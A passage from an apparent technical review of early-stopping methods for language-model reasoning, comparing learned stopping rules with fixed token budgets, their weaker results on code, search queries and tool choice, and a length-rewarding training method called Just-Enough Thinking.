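Dong's team compared stopping rules with a fixed budget, which cuts every trace after the same number of tokens. They required each method to lose at most 5% of questions, and chose its settings using a statistical test on separate calibration questions. Their learned rule combines the number of tokens so far, the confidence and stability of the forced answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait". Across 15 combinations of model and task, it saved an average of 22.7% of tokens, compared with 20.5% for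 the fixed budget. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved more than the fixed budget on GSM8K (50.6% against 33.6%) but less on MMLU-Pro (19.2% against 33.4%).

A stopping rule based only on repeated answers saved less than the fixed budget in 14 of the 15 cases, because of the 5% limit. If a model sometimes repeats a wrong answer, the rule must require many repeats to stay within the limit, which removes most of the saving. The forced answers weren't the cause, since with a cache they added at most 7.2% to the reasoning tokens.

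A fixed budget uses no information about the model's answer, yet it saves about a fifth of the tokens. A large saving is therefore weak evidence that a rule has detected when the model settles, unless the rule also beats a well-chosen budget. A rule's settings also don't transfer reliably between benchmarks. When Dong's team calibrated a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, the rule lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the losses back under 5%.

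### Code, search queries and tools

Most stopping rules assume a short answer that can be forced with little compute and compared with earlier ones, but programs are often too long for this. Answers to the coding problems that Nguyen's team used averaged around 600 tokens. Forcing a complete answer at every check would use up much of the tokens saved by stopping early, so they left methods that need complete answers out of their main coding comparison. Checking only the start of the program doesn't help much, because the first 20 tokens are mostly imports and function declarations, which look the same whether or not the model has solved the problem. Even with a longer token allowance, the methods saved few tokens on code or lost accuracy on most models.

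Datta's results on search queries are more encouraging. When the model stopped 200 tokens early, its query had a similarity of over .95 to its query after full reasoning, compared with under .93 for stopping at random. The team didn't run the searches, so it is unclear whether the small differences would have changed what the model found. They didn't plot a trade-off for tool choice, because the model almost always picked the same tool with no reasoning as with full reasoning. This covers only the choice of one tool from a list, not whether the choice was right or what the model should do next. Scalena's team didn't test tasks with many actions and point out that such tasks may have no single final answer to settle on.

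### Training a model to stop sooner

A developer can also train the model to write shorter traces. Reinforcement learning can reward short traces that reach correct answers only if the model produces some, and reasoning models rarely do. Han and colleagues' method, Just-Enough Thinking, creates them by cutting the model's own traces at several points and adding a sentence that tells it to answer. The method trains the model on the full and shortened versions together.

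The method rewards correctness and format as usual, and adds a bonus for short answers. Among the correct answers to a question, with ℓ for length, the bonus is

α × (1 − δ) × (ℓ_max − ℓ) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min) + δ

where δ is the minimum for any correct answer and α sets how much length matters. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With α = 1 and δ = 0.2, correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Wrong answers earn nothing, however short they are, so the model can't collect the bonus by guessing quickly.

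On a set of Olympiad maths problems, the method shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output by 46.3% and raised accuracy by 4.6%. The gain in accuracy may not come from shorter reasoning, because the method also trained the model on 14,564 maths problems. Training changes the model's reasoning from the first step, so a shorter trace after training doesn't show that the original model had settled on its answer by the point where the shorter trace ends.
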